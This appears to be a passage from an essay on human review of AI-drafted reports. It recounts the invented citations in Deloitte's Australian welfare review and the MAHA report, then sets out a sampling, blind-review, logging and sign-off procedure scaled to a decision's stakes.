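In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published Deloitte's review of the system the department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague and on a subject outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and misspelt the judge's name.

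A corrected version appeared in October with 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte disclosed in this version, but not in the first, that the work had involved a set of tools based on GPT-4o. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

A reviewer could have caught the missing book by looking up every reference, and the false quotation by opening the judgment. Rudge described a harder problem to the *Guardian*. In some places, the new version replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. A reviewer who finds an invented reference should therefore treat the claim as unsupported rather than ask the system for a better citation.

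In May 2025, the White House released a report with similar faults, an assessment of children's health by its Make America Healthy Again commission. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist named as first author of one, a paper on anxiety in adolescents, told NOTUS that she had not written it. The *Washington Post* found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds. The White House described the errors as formatting problems and corrected the report. Searching for each title would also have revealed these errors.

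It is not publicly known whether either report involved several agents. Both show that a well-funded, well-staffed organisation can release a document without anyone looking up its references. They do not show how often this happens, because outsiders check few reports this closely.

### A procedure for releasing the strait report

Suppose the draft on the strait contains 130 factual claims, ten of which are key claims. An analyst first checks each key claim against its sources, using the steps already described.

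For the other 120, she checks a random sample. A program should draw it, since a person tends to pick claims that look suspicious or are easy to check, and the writer agent should have no part in the choice. If she checks n claims and finds no errors, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 9.5% of the system's claims were false, a random sample of 30 would still contain no false claims about one time in 20 (1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095). Finding no errors in 30 claims therefore does not rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

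The formula assumes that the analyst recognises every false claim she checks. If she recognises only, say, 60% of them, p has to be divided by 0.6, which raises the possible error rate.

| Claims checked, with no errors found | Error rate still possible if she recognises every error | If she recognises 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

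These figures describe the system's general error rate. The limit for this report is slightly lower because she has checked 30 of its 120 claims. If she finds no false claims in those 30, the limit is nine false claims among the other 90, assuming she recognizes every false claim she checks. To reach a sample of 300 claims, the ministry can combine samples from several reports by the same version of the system.

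One error in the sample of 30 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 15%. More usefully, the reviewer can trace the error to its source. If the agent researching the legal basis misread a customs law, she should check everything that came from that agent, because errors from one source tend to occur together. If she also wants to check claims that look suspicious, she should do so separately and leave them out of the calculation.

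Next, a second reviewer tests the reasoning without seeing the draft's conclusions. He receives the evidence and the assumptions, but not the key judgments, the probabilities or any headings that reveal them. He writes down what he thinks is happening and how likely a closure is before opening the draft. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, supports this order. In it, 199 people did a nutrition task with AI advice. Designs that forced them to think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice, reduced over-reliance. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so the ministry should expect complaints about this step.

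In the strait case, the second reviewer notices that the traffic figures are missing and writes that he can't tell whether the coast guard is singling anyone out. The draft describes this as very likely. The reviewers should get the figures, or the report should state that nobody has them, rather than compromise on "likely".

This reviewer still sees only the evidence that the agents selected. Someone who knows the country should therefore receive only the ministry's question and list the explanations and outcomes she would expect in a good report. For example, a former diplomat might remember that the coast guard stops more ships whenever its budget is under discussion. If the draft omits that explanation, an agent can look for evidence on it. An hour of this person's time may be more useful than checking another thirty claims.

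Every change should go into a log with the old and new wording, the reason and the name of whoever made it. According to The Cipher Brief's contributor, Ellis asked how analysts should distinguish machine synthesis from human judgment. The log does this without cluttering the report. The ministry should also keep the draft's original probabilities next to the reviewers' revised ones and score both once the outcomes are known. With these scores, the record that The Cipher Brief's practitioners want can also show whether human review improves the forecasts. If the revised probabilities are no better after a few dozen reports, the reviewers should stop adjusting numbers and spend their time on the evidence.

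One named person then signs the report. She needs enough time to read it, access to the log and the authority to refuse, and she should not be the person who bought or built the system. Her statement should describe what people did:

> An AI system drafted this report. We checked all ten key claims against their sources and a random sample of 30 of the other 120. We found one error and corrected it, then checked all the other claims from the agent that made it. Two reviewers disagree about the coast guard's motive, and the report gives both views.

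A signature under "reviewed by a human" would tell the minister much less, because it could mean that somebody read the summary.

### How much review a decision needs

The full procedure may take two or three days, which is too much for a daily summary of shipping news. A rough estimate of what review is worth is

q × d × L

A review is worth about q × d × L, where q is the chance that the draft contains an error that would change the decision, d is the chance that the review catches it, and L is the loss from the wrong decision. Suppose q is 5%, d is 60% and L is 20 million, the extra cost of buying replacement oil that turns out to be unnecessary. The review is then worth about 600,000, far more than the cost of three people's time for a few days. If the report only helps an official prepare for a routine meeting, L is close to zero and so is the value of a long review.

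Reversibility affects L, because a mistake does less harm if the ministry can undo it. Asking a supplier for a price commits the ministry to nothing. An order may carry a cancellation fee, and a public accusation against the coastal state is very hard to take back.

| Use of the report | Example | Review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading | Daily summary of news on the strait | Automatic checks and a label stating that nobody has reviewed it; an analyst samples claims every month |
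| A cheap decision that can be undone | Asking suppliers for prices | One analyst checks the key claims |
| An expensive decision, or one that is hard to undo | Buying replacement oil | The full procedure |
| A decision that puts lives at risk | Asking for warships to escort tankers | The full procedure, and a separate analysis by people who have not seen the draft |

Reports reviewed only as background reading sometimes end up informing decisions. For example, an official may copy a sentence from the daily summary into a paper for the minister. The category label should therefore appear on the key judgments as well as the cover, and anyone who wants to use a judgment for a decision should request the missing checks first.

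In an emergency, the ministry can adapt ODNI's 30-day rule by using a much shorter limit. If a tanker is on fire in the strait and the minister needs a report within two hours, an analyst checks the claims behind the recommended action, and the report lists everything left unchecked. The remaining checks follow within two days, and the ministry then sends out a new version. Until then, the ministry should prefer actions it can undo, such as paying a supplier to hold a cargo.

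The ministry also needs a way to withdraw a report. It should keep a list of everyone who received each version, so that it can send them a correction if the port authority later finds that three of the seven tankers were bound for another country. Replacing the file on the server would not alert an official who has already printed the old version. The correction should state which judgment has changed and which decisions may have depended on it.
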